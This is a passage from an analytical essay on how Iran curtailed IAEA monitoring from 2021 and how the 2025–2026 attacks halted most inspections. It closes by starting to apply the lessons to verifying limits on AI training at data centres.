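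The bargain was also uneven from Iran's side. Iran had to export its uranium and disable the Arak core before it received the main sanctions relief, and a US president could then withdraw that relief with a signature. A government that expects to lose the relief has good reason to prepare to reverse its own concessions, for example by buying spare reactor tubes.

It is harder to tell whether binding commitments would have lasted longer. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the JCPOA's extra measures but agreed to keep carrying out its safeguards agreement "without limitation", and routine inspections continued until the attacks of June 2025. This suggests that a treaty in force lasts longer than a voluntary promise. Modified Code 3.1 is evidence against that, since on the IAEA's reading it was just as binding and Iran stopped applying it anyway. The most likely explanation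 is that ending the safeguards agreement would have had worse consequences. To end it lawfully, Iran would have had to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other governments would probably have taken as a sign that it meant to build a bomb. Iran had already stopped applying the code once, in 2007, and the Board had made no finding of non-compliance over it.

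## How Iran cut monitoring from 2021 and what the lost cameras cost

President Hassan Rouhani's government cut inspections in February 2021 to comply with a law it had tried to stop. Officials risked prosecution if they disobeyed the law, so they had little freedom to compromise with the IAEA. Under the compromise they reached, the agency's cameras kept running but Iran held on to the recordings.

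### The law of December 2020

Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, in late November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Less than a week later, parliament passed the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests". Fassihi and Sanger (2020), in *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors*, described it as a response to the killing. That probably explains the timing, but the law doesn't mention Fakhrizadeh and deals mostly with enrichment and sanctions. According to the translation in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*, it ordered Iran's atomic energy organisation to:

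- enrich uranium to 20% at once and stockpile at least 120 kg of it a year
- raise its output of enriched uranium to at least 500 kg a month
- start running at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, which are more advanced than Iran's original IR-1 model, within three months
- open a uranium metal plant at Isfahan within five months.

Article 6 gave the government two months to end all inspections beyond the safeguards agreement, including those under the Additional Protocol. These inspections could continue only if the other powers still in the deal (France, Germany, the United Kingdom, China and Russia) met their commitments, banking relations returned to normal, and Iran could sell its oil freely and bring the money home. A second translation, NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, has the same deadline and conditions.

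Those five powers could hardly have met the conditions, because the sanctions that kept foreign banks and oil buyers away were American. Joe Biden, who favoured diplomacy, became US president on 20 January 2021, about five weeks before the inspections stopped.

Rouhani said the bill would harm diplomacy. The Guardian Council, a panel of 12 clerics and jurists that can veto legislation, extended parliament's deadline from one month to two. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif then promised to carry out the law.

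Iran told the IAEA that it could reverse all these steps. It offered to do so, in a note the IAEA published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), if the other participants met their commitments and fully removed the sanctions. The law, however, sets a date for stopping inspections but none for restarting them. If the other powers lifted every sanction, including those over human rights and military programmes, the government would report to parliament, and two committees would assess the report. An Iranian government that reached a deal might therefore have needed parliament's agreement before letting inspectors back in.

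The law took effect on 25 December 2020. Iran chose 23 February, the sixtieth day after that, for the halt. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wrote on 11 February that without these measures his agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its work. His warning appears in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a report dated 23 February. (The agency's other regular reports on the JCPOA share this title.)

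### What stopped on 23 February 2021

Iran's letter of 15 February, which the IAEA passed to its Board the next day, listed eight things that would stop:

- the Additional Protocol
- modified Code 3.1
- modern monitoring technology and the IAEA's long-term presence
- extra checks on uranium ore concentrate
- extra checks on enrichment
- access under the JCPOA
- monitoring and verification of the voluntary measures
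- extra checks on the making of centrifuge parts.

"Access" meant the 24-day procedure.

The table shows the practical effects, mostly as the IAEA described them in September 2021.

| Subject | What inspectors lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Daily access on request, readings from online monitors and electronic seals | Regular visits |
| Enriched uranium | Measurement of gas still inside the pipes and machines | Checks on uranium after it left the cascades, and a full inventory once a year |
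| Centrifuges | Footage of machines in storage and of mechanical tests | Counts of machines installed at declared plants |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Iran's declarations, checks on the stock, footage from the workshops | Nothing |
| Uranium ore concentrate | All information on production, purchases and deliveries | Visits to the conversion plant |
| Heavy water, which some reactors use | Figures for production and stocks | Satellite images of the plant |
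| Undeclared locations | Complementary access and the 24-day procedure | The right to ask for a special inspection |

Iran did less than the letter announced in one respect. It went on issuing long-term visas to inspectors and providing them with working space.

### Recordings that the IAEA could not watch

Grossi flew to Tehran and reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" on 21 February with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Under it, Iran would keep applying its safeguards agreement in full. For up to three months, the IAEA would "continue with its necessary verification and monitoring activities" as set out in a technical annex. The two sides did not publish the annex, which Iran said listed its key facilities.

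The day after the joint statement, Iran's atomic energy organisation denied that any inspections under the JCPOA would go on, though the statement could easily have suggested that some would. In a note published as IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA*, it explained that the cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and the IAEA would have no access to them. Iran would hand the recordings over if sanctions ended within three months and delete them otherwise.

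The arrangement suited both sides. Iran could tell parliament that inspections beyond the safeguards agreement had ended, as the law required, and it had something to trade in the talks on reviving the deal. The IAEA could hope to reconstruct the missing months later, but in the meantime it knew nothing about what the cameras were filming.

The three-month understanding ended on 24 May 2021 without a deal on sanctions. Grossi and Salehi agreed that for another month the equipment would keep running and Iran would store the data. But four days later Iran said in a letter that it had decided not to extend the understanding, though it would keep the existing recordings for up to a month. On 17 June Grossi asked Iran what would happen after 24 June. The IAEA told its Board on 25 June that Iran had not replied.

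Iranian officials later indicated informally that the cameras were still running. The IAEA couldn't check this because it had not serviced the cameras since May. Its standard practice is to service equipment every three months if the equipment doesn't regularly send data to Vienna. Grossi asked for access between 21 and 29 August to service the equipment and replace the storage media, but Iran did not allow it. On 7 September he told the Board that the agency's confidence in its ability to maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined".

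### The damaged cameras at Karaj

The IAEA had already lost some of its evidence because of an apparent act of sabotage on 23 June 2021 at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran. Iran made rotor tubes and bellows there, and four IAEA cameras monitored the work. Iran removed the cameras after the incident and did not answer the agency's July request to examine them.

Inspectors finally saw the cameras on 4 September. One was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three and sealed them without viewing the contents. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. An unnamed official said in Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* that the attack had destroyed the storage device too. That is possible, but the inspectors could not confirm it.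 The question was still open in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

On 12 September Grossi reached a new arrangement in Tehran with Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor. Inspectors could service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, and the recordings would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. Inspectors did this from 20 to 22 September everywhere except Karaj, the one workshop where the cameras were already gone. Iran turned them away from Karaj on 26 September, which the IAEA called contrary to the agreed terms. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that Karaj had never been part of the arrangement and that the phrase "identified equipment" was used for that reason, Reuters (2021) reported. The joint statement doesn't identify the equipment, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Grossi had evidently accepted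 wording loose enough for Iran to exclude Karaj.

Iran also alleged that the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras to plan their attack. Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, noted that Iran offered no evidence, and the IAEA denied the claim. The agency had not seen any footage from the workshop for four months before the attack, so its recordings could hardly have given the saboteurs fresh information. A camera with a hidden transmitter could have. To address that fear, the two sides reached an agreement, which the IAEA announced on 15 December, that Iranian security and judicial officials would examine a sample camera while inspectors watched. The agency would then install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month.

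It did so, but The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* pointed out that inspectors would still not see what the cameras filmed. Nothing had recorded work at the site for about six months, and the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in that time. Iran was also opening new workshops. On 13 April 2022 it told the agency that machines for making rotor tubes and bellows would start running at a new site that day (IAEA, 2022). It let the agency put cameras in new workshops at Isfahan and Natanz.

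### The removal of 27 cameras in June 2022

From September 2021 Iran allowed servicing every three months, and the sealed recordings accumulated. On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran for not explaining the uranium traces at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Thirty members voted for it and only Russia and China voted against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*.

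Iran began to retaliate before the Board voted, announcing that it was disconnecting some cameras in anticipation of the resolution, according to AFP's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras* (2022). On the day of the vote, it shut off two devices that monitored enrichment at Natanz, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reported. It also wrote to the agency that day to say that all equipment beyond its safeguards agreement would have to be removed. Inspectors took the equipment down between 9 and 11 June and stored it under seal in Iran.

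Inspectors removed 27 cameras, according to the full count the IAEA gave in September 2022, though news reports sometimes loosely call them "cameras or monitoring devices". Inspectors also removed the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at the heavy-water plant. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 other cameras stayed because they were part of the safeguards agreement.

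Removing the cameras did more lasting damage than the halt of February 2021. Until June 2022, most of what inspectors had missed was still on storage media in Iran, and a political agreement could have released it. No recordings existed for the period after the removal. Grossi told reporters that it would be "a fatal blow" if the two sides found no solution within three to four weeks. The IAEA explained in its report of 9 June that if the cameras went back up within that time and the old recordings stayed under seal, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings. A longer interruption would require much more intrusive checks. The agency had no cameras in any of the workshops for almost eleven months.

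### A partial return in 2023, and fewer expert inspectors

Grossi returned to Tehran in March 2023. In the IAEA's *Joint Statement by the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (2023), dated 4 March, Iran agreed "on a voluntary basis" to allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities", and the two sides left the details to a later meeting. Grossi told reporters that Iran had agreed to the return of cameras and other devices covering centrifuge parts, heavy water and ore concentrate. None of this was in the joint statement, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Recent IAEA NPT Safeguards Report* observed. The E3 later said, in a statement published as the UK government's *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, that Iran had agreed to the joint statement only a few hours before a Board meeting.

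At first Iran carried out part of what Grossi had described. By early May inspectors had installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant, and cameras in centrifuge workshops at Isfahan. *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site* (Iran International, 2023) reports that an Iranian spokesman put the number of cameras at ten. Grossi told the Board in June that there had been progress but "not as much as I had hoped", according to the IAEA (2023).

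Iran would not let inspectors see the new footage. On 7 June it wrote that parliament's law had ended all transparency measures under the JCPOA, and that the joint statement covered neither the recordings of 2021 and 2022 nor the new ones. It also ignored a request to service the cameras in mid-August. Inspectors serviced them on 2 September, a month late, and left the data in Iran under both sides' seals. On 28 August Iran refused to allow cameras at another site that made rotor tubes and bellows. In September the IAEA reported no further progress.

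On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew the accreditation of several IAEA inspectors, having recently done the same to another. Grossi said in an IAEA statement (2023) that they were among the agency's most experienced experts and had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*.

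The earlier cuts had affected measures that Iran regarded as voluntary, but these inspectors worked under the binding safeguards agreement. That agreement lets a state reject individual inspectors, so Iran could weaken inspections without openly breaking the rules. Iran's foreign ministry called the decision a response to "political abuses" by the United States and the E3, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Those four governments replied in the *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office, that the decision would undermine the agency's ability to do its job. Grossi later called the decision unprecedented. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reported that the Board took no action at its November meeting.

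In September 2025 Iran still had 122 accredited inspectors on its list, not far below the 130 to 150 in the JCPOA. But that number is a poor measure of the expertise the agency lost. Newcomers can read seal numbers, but they are less likely than specialists to notice that someone has changed how the pipes connect two cascades.

### How inspectors lose count of centrifuge parts

Inspectors track rotor tubes by starting with a count, adding the tubes the workshop makes, subtracting those that break and comparing the result with the tubes they can see. The numbers in this example are invented.

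Suppose inspectors count every tube in Iran, including those inside assembled machines, and find 1,000. Over the next four months, cameras film the workshop making 800 more, and inspectors examine the remains of 100 broken tubes. There should now be 1,700, and inspectors find that many in the stores and enrichment plants. If they had found only 1,500, they would know to ask about the other 200.

Then the cameras stop for six months. Iran declares that it made 500 tubes in that time and shows them to the inspectors, bringing their count to 2,200. But the inspectors know from earlier footage that the workshop can make up to 250 a month, or 1,500 in six months, so Iran could have made another 1,000 and stored them elsewhere. If each centrifuge needs one tube and a cascade has 174 centrifuges, 1,000 tubes would be enough for five secret cascades.

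| Stage | Made, according to Iran | Most the known workshop could have made | Tubes that may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | – | – | 1,000 |
| Four months on camera, 100 broken | 800 | 800 (filmed) | 1,700 |
| Six months without cameras | 500 | 1,500 | 2,200 to 3,200 |
| Eleven more months without cameras | 1,200 | 2,750 | 3,400 to 5,950 |
| The same period, if other workshops may exist | 1,200 | Unknown | 3,400 or more |

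New cameras would stop the range from widening at that workshop but would not narrow it. Inspectors could film every tube from then on and still not know whether 2,550 older ones were stored in a tunnel somewhere. The last row shows a worse problem. The upper limit depended on knowing every workshop, so once Iran can set up production machines somewhere else without telling anyone, inspectors can no longer calculate one.

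In February 2021 the IAEA had a good starting count because it was still monitoring all declared rotor tubes and bellows and the process of making them. But Iran was already making some tubes from carbon fibre that the agency had not kept under surveillance. With a complete record of the fibre, inspectors could have estimated how many tubes it would make, as a second check on production.

Sealed recordings covered most of the sixteen months to June 2022, except for a gap of about six months at Karaj. After that there was no footage until the cameras returned to Isfahan, and at least one other production site still had no cameras. Iran had meanwhile moved some of the work between workshops, so the assumption that production took place at one known site with a known capacity no longer held.

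### What the IAEA could not recover, and what it still knew

The agency grew more pessimistic with each year. In June 2022 it had already ruled out recovering a full record of rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021, because of the data lost at Karaj, but it still hoped to check Iran's declarations for consistency. By November 2022 the IAEA expected that a new baseline would take a considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. It set out what the work would involve if Iran returned to the deal:

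- Inspectors would check that the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and genuine, and compare them with Iran's declarations.
- Iran would hand over all its records for the whole period.
- Inspectors would test those records by other means, including visits under the Additional Protocol.

Even if all this went well, the agency expected it would be considerably difficult to confirm how many centrifuges and how much heavy water and ore concentrate Iran had. It could not rule out that Iran's output after June 2022 differed greatly from what inspectors had previously seen at the declared sites.

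By September 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. It had earlier described restoring that knowledge as a matter of time and effort. The loss resulted mainly from Iran's decisions in 2021 and 2022, not from the attacks of June 2025.

The agency said in these reports that it could no longer rule out that Iran was hiding centrifuges, and the rotor tube example supports that assessment. It did not accuse Iran of hiding any.

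Inspectors knew far more about enriched uranium. From February 2021 the agency could only estimate the total stockpile, because it could not measure the gas still inside the cascades and relied partly on Iran's numbers. But it could verify the uranium once Iran had taken it out of the process, and each plant had a full inventory once a year. This kept most of the uncertainty small and temporary. By early November 2022, for example, inspectors had verified 98.4 kg of the 60% enriched uranium hexafluoride made at the Natanz pilot plant since April 2021.

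Inspectors could also still detect unexpected enrichment. At Fordow in January 2023 they found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, far above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran sent an explanation and data in March, and the agency concluded that the data were "not inconsistent" with the explanation and asked no further questions.

Inspectors were in the main Natanz plant on 27 May 2025, at Fordow on 10 June and in the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, two days before Israel attacked. They knew of 125 full-sized cascades containing more than 20,000 centrifuges in the three plants. They estimated that, besides its uranium enriched to about 60%, Iran had 6,024 kg enriched to no more than 5% and 184 kg enriched to no more than 20%.

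So in early June 2025 the IAEA had a good account of the uranium and machines in Iran's declared plants, but a poor account of the centrifuges and ore that could supply an undeclared plant. The JCPOA's extra monitoring was meant to close that gap.

### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iran made its fullest case in its note of January 2021. It said that the United States had imposed more than 180 new sanctions since leaving the deal, bringing the number of sanctioned people and organisations to 1,553. The Europeans, it said, had issued statements of support but had not found a working way to protect trade. It also said that certain countries and international organisations had stayed silent about the sabotage at Natanz and the killing of Fakhrizadeh. Iran concluded that it was entitled to restore the balance by withdrawing voluntary measures.

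Much of this is fair. Iran exaggerated when it wrote that it had "not benefitted from the deal so far", since it had received sanctions relief for more than two years. But it had lost the main benefit, and its security concerns were real. Sabotage continued after the law passed. The apparent attack on Karaj set back Iran's production, but it also destroyed one of the cameras that other governments relied on to learn what Iran was making, and the IAEA could not replace the lost evidence.

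The E3 responded on 7 December 2020 that the new law was incompatible with the JCPOA and Iran's wider nuclear commitments. They urged Iran not to carry it out because it would jeopardize the chance of diplomacy with the incoming Biden administration. The warning was reasonable, but they did not offer to fix the trade problem Iran was complaining about. In March 2023, the UK government's *E3 statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2023) noted Iran's new promises and praised the agency's professional and impartial work.

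The IAEA mostly avoided the argument over who had broken the deal first. Grossi insisted that modified Code 3.1 was binding, but otherwise he mainly addressed the consequences of Iran's steps. Iran kept describing those steps as reversible, and the cameras could be reinstalled in a few days. But the agency argued that it could not later film the months it had missed, so each month of delay made the original arrangement harder to restore.

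Iran's reasons fit the halt of February 2021 better than the removal of the cameras in June 2022. By then Iran had withheld the footage for sixteen months, so removing the cameras gave it little extra secrecy unless it expected to hand over the recordings one day. The removal was also a response to a resolution about uranium traces at undeclared sites, a matter that fell under Iran's binding safeguards agreement and had nothing to do with American sanctions. Governments on the Board could reasonably conclude that Iran would respond to the next resolution, on any subject, by cutting monitoring further.

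## How military attacks ended most of the remaining inspections

Before June 2025, Iran's main condition for restoring the monitoring it had withdrawn was the lifting of American sanctions, which other governments could at least discuss. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran also demanded an end to the threat of further attacks, which the IAEA had no power to guarantee. The information inspectors wanted, such as where Iran now kept its enriched uranium, could also help someone plan another attack.

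### From the first attacks to the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on the night of 21–22 June. The IAEA itself stopped its inspections when the attacks began, before Iran had refused any, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

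On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Unlike the law of December 2020, this one affected the safeguards agreement itself. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. According to the IAEA's report of 12 November 2025, he asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the bombed plants, but offered to adapt the agency's methods to Iran's security concerns.

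Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station on 27 August. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement on restarting inspections. The IAEA would keep giving advance notice of visits to undamaged facilities, and technical staff would review the approach for each site. Iran would report on the bombed facilities and the uranium in them "at the earliest possible time". As the IAEA describes it, the agreement set no date for that report.

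Over the next two days the agency gave notice of inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan. Iran at first opened only one of them, the Tehran Research Reactor. It opened three more in Tehran after the agency complained on 6 October. In a letter of 11 November, Iran said that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council, although a treaty already required it to allow the inspections.

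Iran never sent the report on the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that Iran had already called the Cairo agreement void in public, but Iran gave formal notice only on 20 November, after the Board criticized it in a resolution. Visits to undamaged facilities still continued into February 2026, so they apparently depended less on the agreement than on what Iran was willing to show.

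### The Isfahan enrichment plant

No inspector has ever seen Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to the agency's request for an immediate visit. Inspectors planned to go the next day to study the design documents and check the building against them. Israel attacked Iran before the visit, and the agency cancelled it.

Five months later the IAEA did not know where the plant was, whether it held nuclear material or whether the attacks had damaged it. It asked again on 6 February 2026. Iran replied that day that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not say what was inside. On 18 February the agency proposed studying the design documents elsewhere, for instance at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, which would have let Iran begin the process without taking anyone to the site.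 The second round of attacks started ten days later.

In November 2026, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location, condition or contents. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at an entrance there, but the agency's analysts could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

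Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1 explains much of this gap. If Iran had followed the code, the IAEA would probably have known the plant's location well before June 2025. Because Iran declared the plant so late, one cancelled visit left the agency with almost no information about it.

Iranian officials could draw the opposite lesson. Inspectors knew where the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were, and Israel and the United States bombed them. No evidence suggests that the attackers relied on the IAEA for these locations, which had been public for years. Iran declared the Isfahan plant only a day before Israel attacked, which was hardly enough time to plan the campaign. But Iran now had a military reason to withhold the Isfahan plant's location, besides any wish to hide the work there.

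### The second war and the June 2026 memorandum

In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva and advised on verification. According to the IAEA's report of 27 February, technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months. Both wars began while Iran was negotiating with the United States, which gave Iran little reason to think that cooperation would protect it.

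Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy-water production plant near Arak. At Bushehr, the attacks damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days, a period they could extend. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces its 14 paragraphs. None of them sets a date for inspectors to return, or mentions access to nuclear sites at all. These passages matter most for inspection:

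- Paragraph 8 leaves the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a mechanism that the two sides would agree later. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA".
- Paragraph 9 commits Iran to maintaining the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme until there is a final deal.
- Paragraph 13 makes talks on the final deal conditional on both sides starting to carry out other promises, including the ceasefire, the end of the US naval blockade, waivers for Iranian oil sales and the release of frozen funds.

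The two governments soon gave different accounts of what this meant. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying, after talks in Switzerland, that the United States, Iran and the IAEA would discuss inspections that week. Kazem Gharibabadi, by then Iran's deputy foreign minister, wrote on 24 June that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities and nuclear materials". He said the final agreement would settle the matter.

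Grossi sided with the American reading. The same day, he said of inspections, "This is going to happen," according to the South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026). Two days later he argued that nobody could comply with the memorandum unless the IAEA had access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* contrasted this with Tehran's position that key sites would stay closed until a final deal was reached and sanctions were lifted. Iran was now bargaining over its security demands as well as sanctions.

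Grossi was right that inspectors cannot supervise the dilution of uranium they cannot reach. But the memorandum's text supports Iran's position on timing, because dilution depends on the schedule for lifting sanctions and on a mechanism still to be agreed. The safeguards agreement, which the memorandum did not suspend, was the stronger basis for demanding immediate access. Relying on the memorandum risked suggesting that Iran owed access only as part of a new deal.

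The promise in paragraph 9 was also impossible to check. In June 2026 the IAEA could not describe the state of Iran's enrichment programme, so it had no baseline for judging whether Iran had changed anything. Paragraph 12 provided for a mechanism to monitor the memorandum but did not specify who would run it or what they could visit. In paragraph 7 the United States committed to ending the IAEA Board's resolutions on Iran as part of the final deal. One of those resolutions requires Grossi to report on Iran's uranium every quarter.

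Critics noticed how much the memorandum had postponed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, called it a free pass on treaty violations until a final deal. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* supported the memorandum but observed that American officials had said little about verification, and urged them to get inspectors back into all of Iran's nuclear sites as soon as possible.

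The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. When the 60 days ended in mid-August, inspectors had not returned to any bombed site.

### What inspectors could check by November 2026

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, of which 13 escaped damage in June 2025. The table shows where inspectors went before and after the second round of attacks.

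| Facilities | Number | June 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 28 February to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station, including units under construction | 3 | Visited from August 2025 | Visited 1–3 June and 12–15 September |
| Undamaged research facilities in Tehran | 4 | Visited in autumn 2025 | No visits |
| Undamaged facilities at Isfahan | 4 | Visited by late January 2026 | No visits |
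| Karaj waste store | 1 | Visited 15 February 2026 | No visits |
| Karun power station, in early construction with no nuclear material | 1 | No visits | No visits |
| Facilities damaged in June 2025 | 8 | No visits | No visits |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | 1 | No visits | No visits |

Inspectors also visited a smaller declared location in Tehran on 14 February 2026. By then they had been to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material. Two weeks later they lost access to all of them except Bushehr.

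Some news reports leave out these visits. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report from 13 November, called Bushehr the only facility inspected "since last June". That is wrong if it means June 2025, but right for the period since 28 February 2026. The Pioneer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* had been more precise in June, because it counted from the agency's February report. In September, The Jerusalem Post described the IAEA as "completely blind" since at least June 2025. This ignores the winter's visits but fairly describes the bombed sites, which had held most of the uranium that worried other governments.

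The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began.

| Form and enrichment level | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

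Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The agency calculated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. Grossi has warned that the full 440.9 kg could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

The IAEA aims to check uranium enriched to 20% or more every month. By mid-November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. It could not tell governments how much enriched uranium Iran still had, how enriched it was or where it was. The Arms Control Association thought that the uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Iranian officials have said that Iran is no longer enriching because of the damage to its plants, but the agency cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped.

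Unlike missed camera footage, uranium can be measured again if inspectors find it. But bombing makes any shortfall hard to interpret. Suppose inspectors return and find 397 of the 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The missing 44 kg, enough for one bomb, might be buried under a collapsed tunnel, or Iran might have moved it to another site. Iran could blame the attacks, and inspectors might be unable to disprove that without excavating the rubble.

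### Whether inspections can wait until the threats end

Iran doesn't claim to have left its safeguards agreement. In November 2026 it reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to carry out the agreement in full once legal and practical conditions allowed. It had told the IAEA in February that attacks and threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added that inspectors could not visit damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. In September Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that Iran considered the demand for normal inspections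 "irrational".

By November Iran was citing public threats by the US president to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the agency's information. This worry is somewhat reasonable, because the report that Iran owes the agency would have to cover the condition of the bombed plants and the uranium they held, which would be useful to a government planning another attack.

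Grossi rejected Iran's main argument in a letter of 3 February 2026, writing that the cooperation the safeguards agreement required could not depend on removing "perceived threats". If it could, a state might stop inspections in any serious crisis, when other governments would most need to know what was happening to its uranium. The IAEA did accept part of Iran's complaint. In its June 2026 report, it called the situation unprecedented and cited a resolution in which its member states said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. In November it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" and said inspectors could return at short notice.

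The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that American and European governments pressed Iran at the Board that month to let inspections resume at the bombed sites. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, answered in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim.

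Najafi was right about how inspections stopped, because on both occasions the IAEA halted them when the bombing began. The United States was also in an awkward position, asking Iran to open its sites while the US president threatened to bomb them. But Iran's conduct weakens the claim that inspections are impracticable. Between the two wars, it admitted inspectors to 12 undamaged facilities while complaining of the same threats. It also let them into Bushehr twice after the attacks had damaged a structure near the reactor, though a visit there reveals little that Iran would want to hide, because Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

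Fear of a leak explains the missing written report better than danger at the bombed sites does, but Iran has offered no date for ending the delay. Meanwhile, other governments have to guess what happened to the uranium enriched to 60%. If they assume the worst, another attack becomes more likely.

On 7 December 2026, Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks. He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

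## How a fixed access deadline would work at AI data centres

An access deadline is useful only if the evidence is still there when inspectors arrive. In Iran, uranium particles often outlasted delays much longer than 24 days. A data centre leaves no such residue. Its operator might also finish making what an agreement prohibits within a few weeks.

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the many multiplications that modern AI requires. Companies mount thousands of these chips in racks inside data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. During a training run, the chips process data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The finished model is essentially a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic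 operations it uses. Several proposed agreements would limit this number, partly because more capable models have generally needed more computation and partly because computation requires chips, which inspectors can count.

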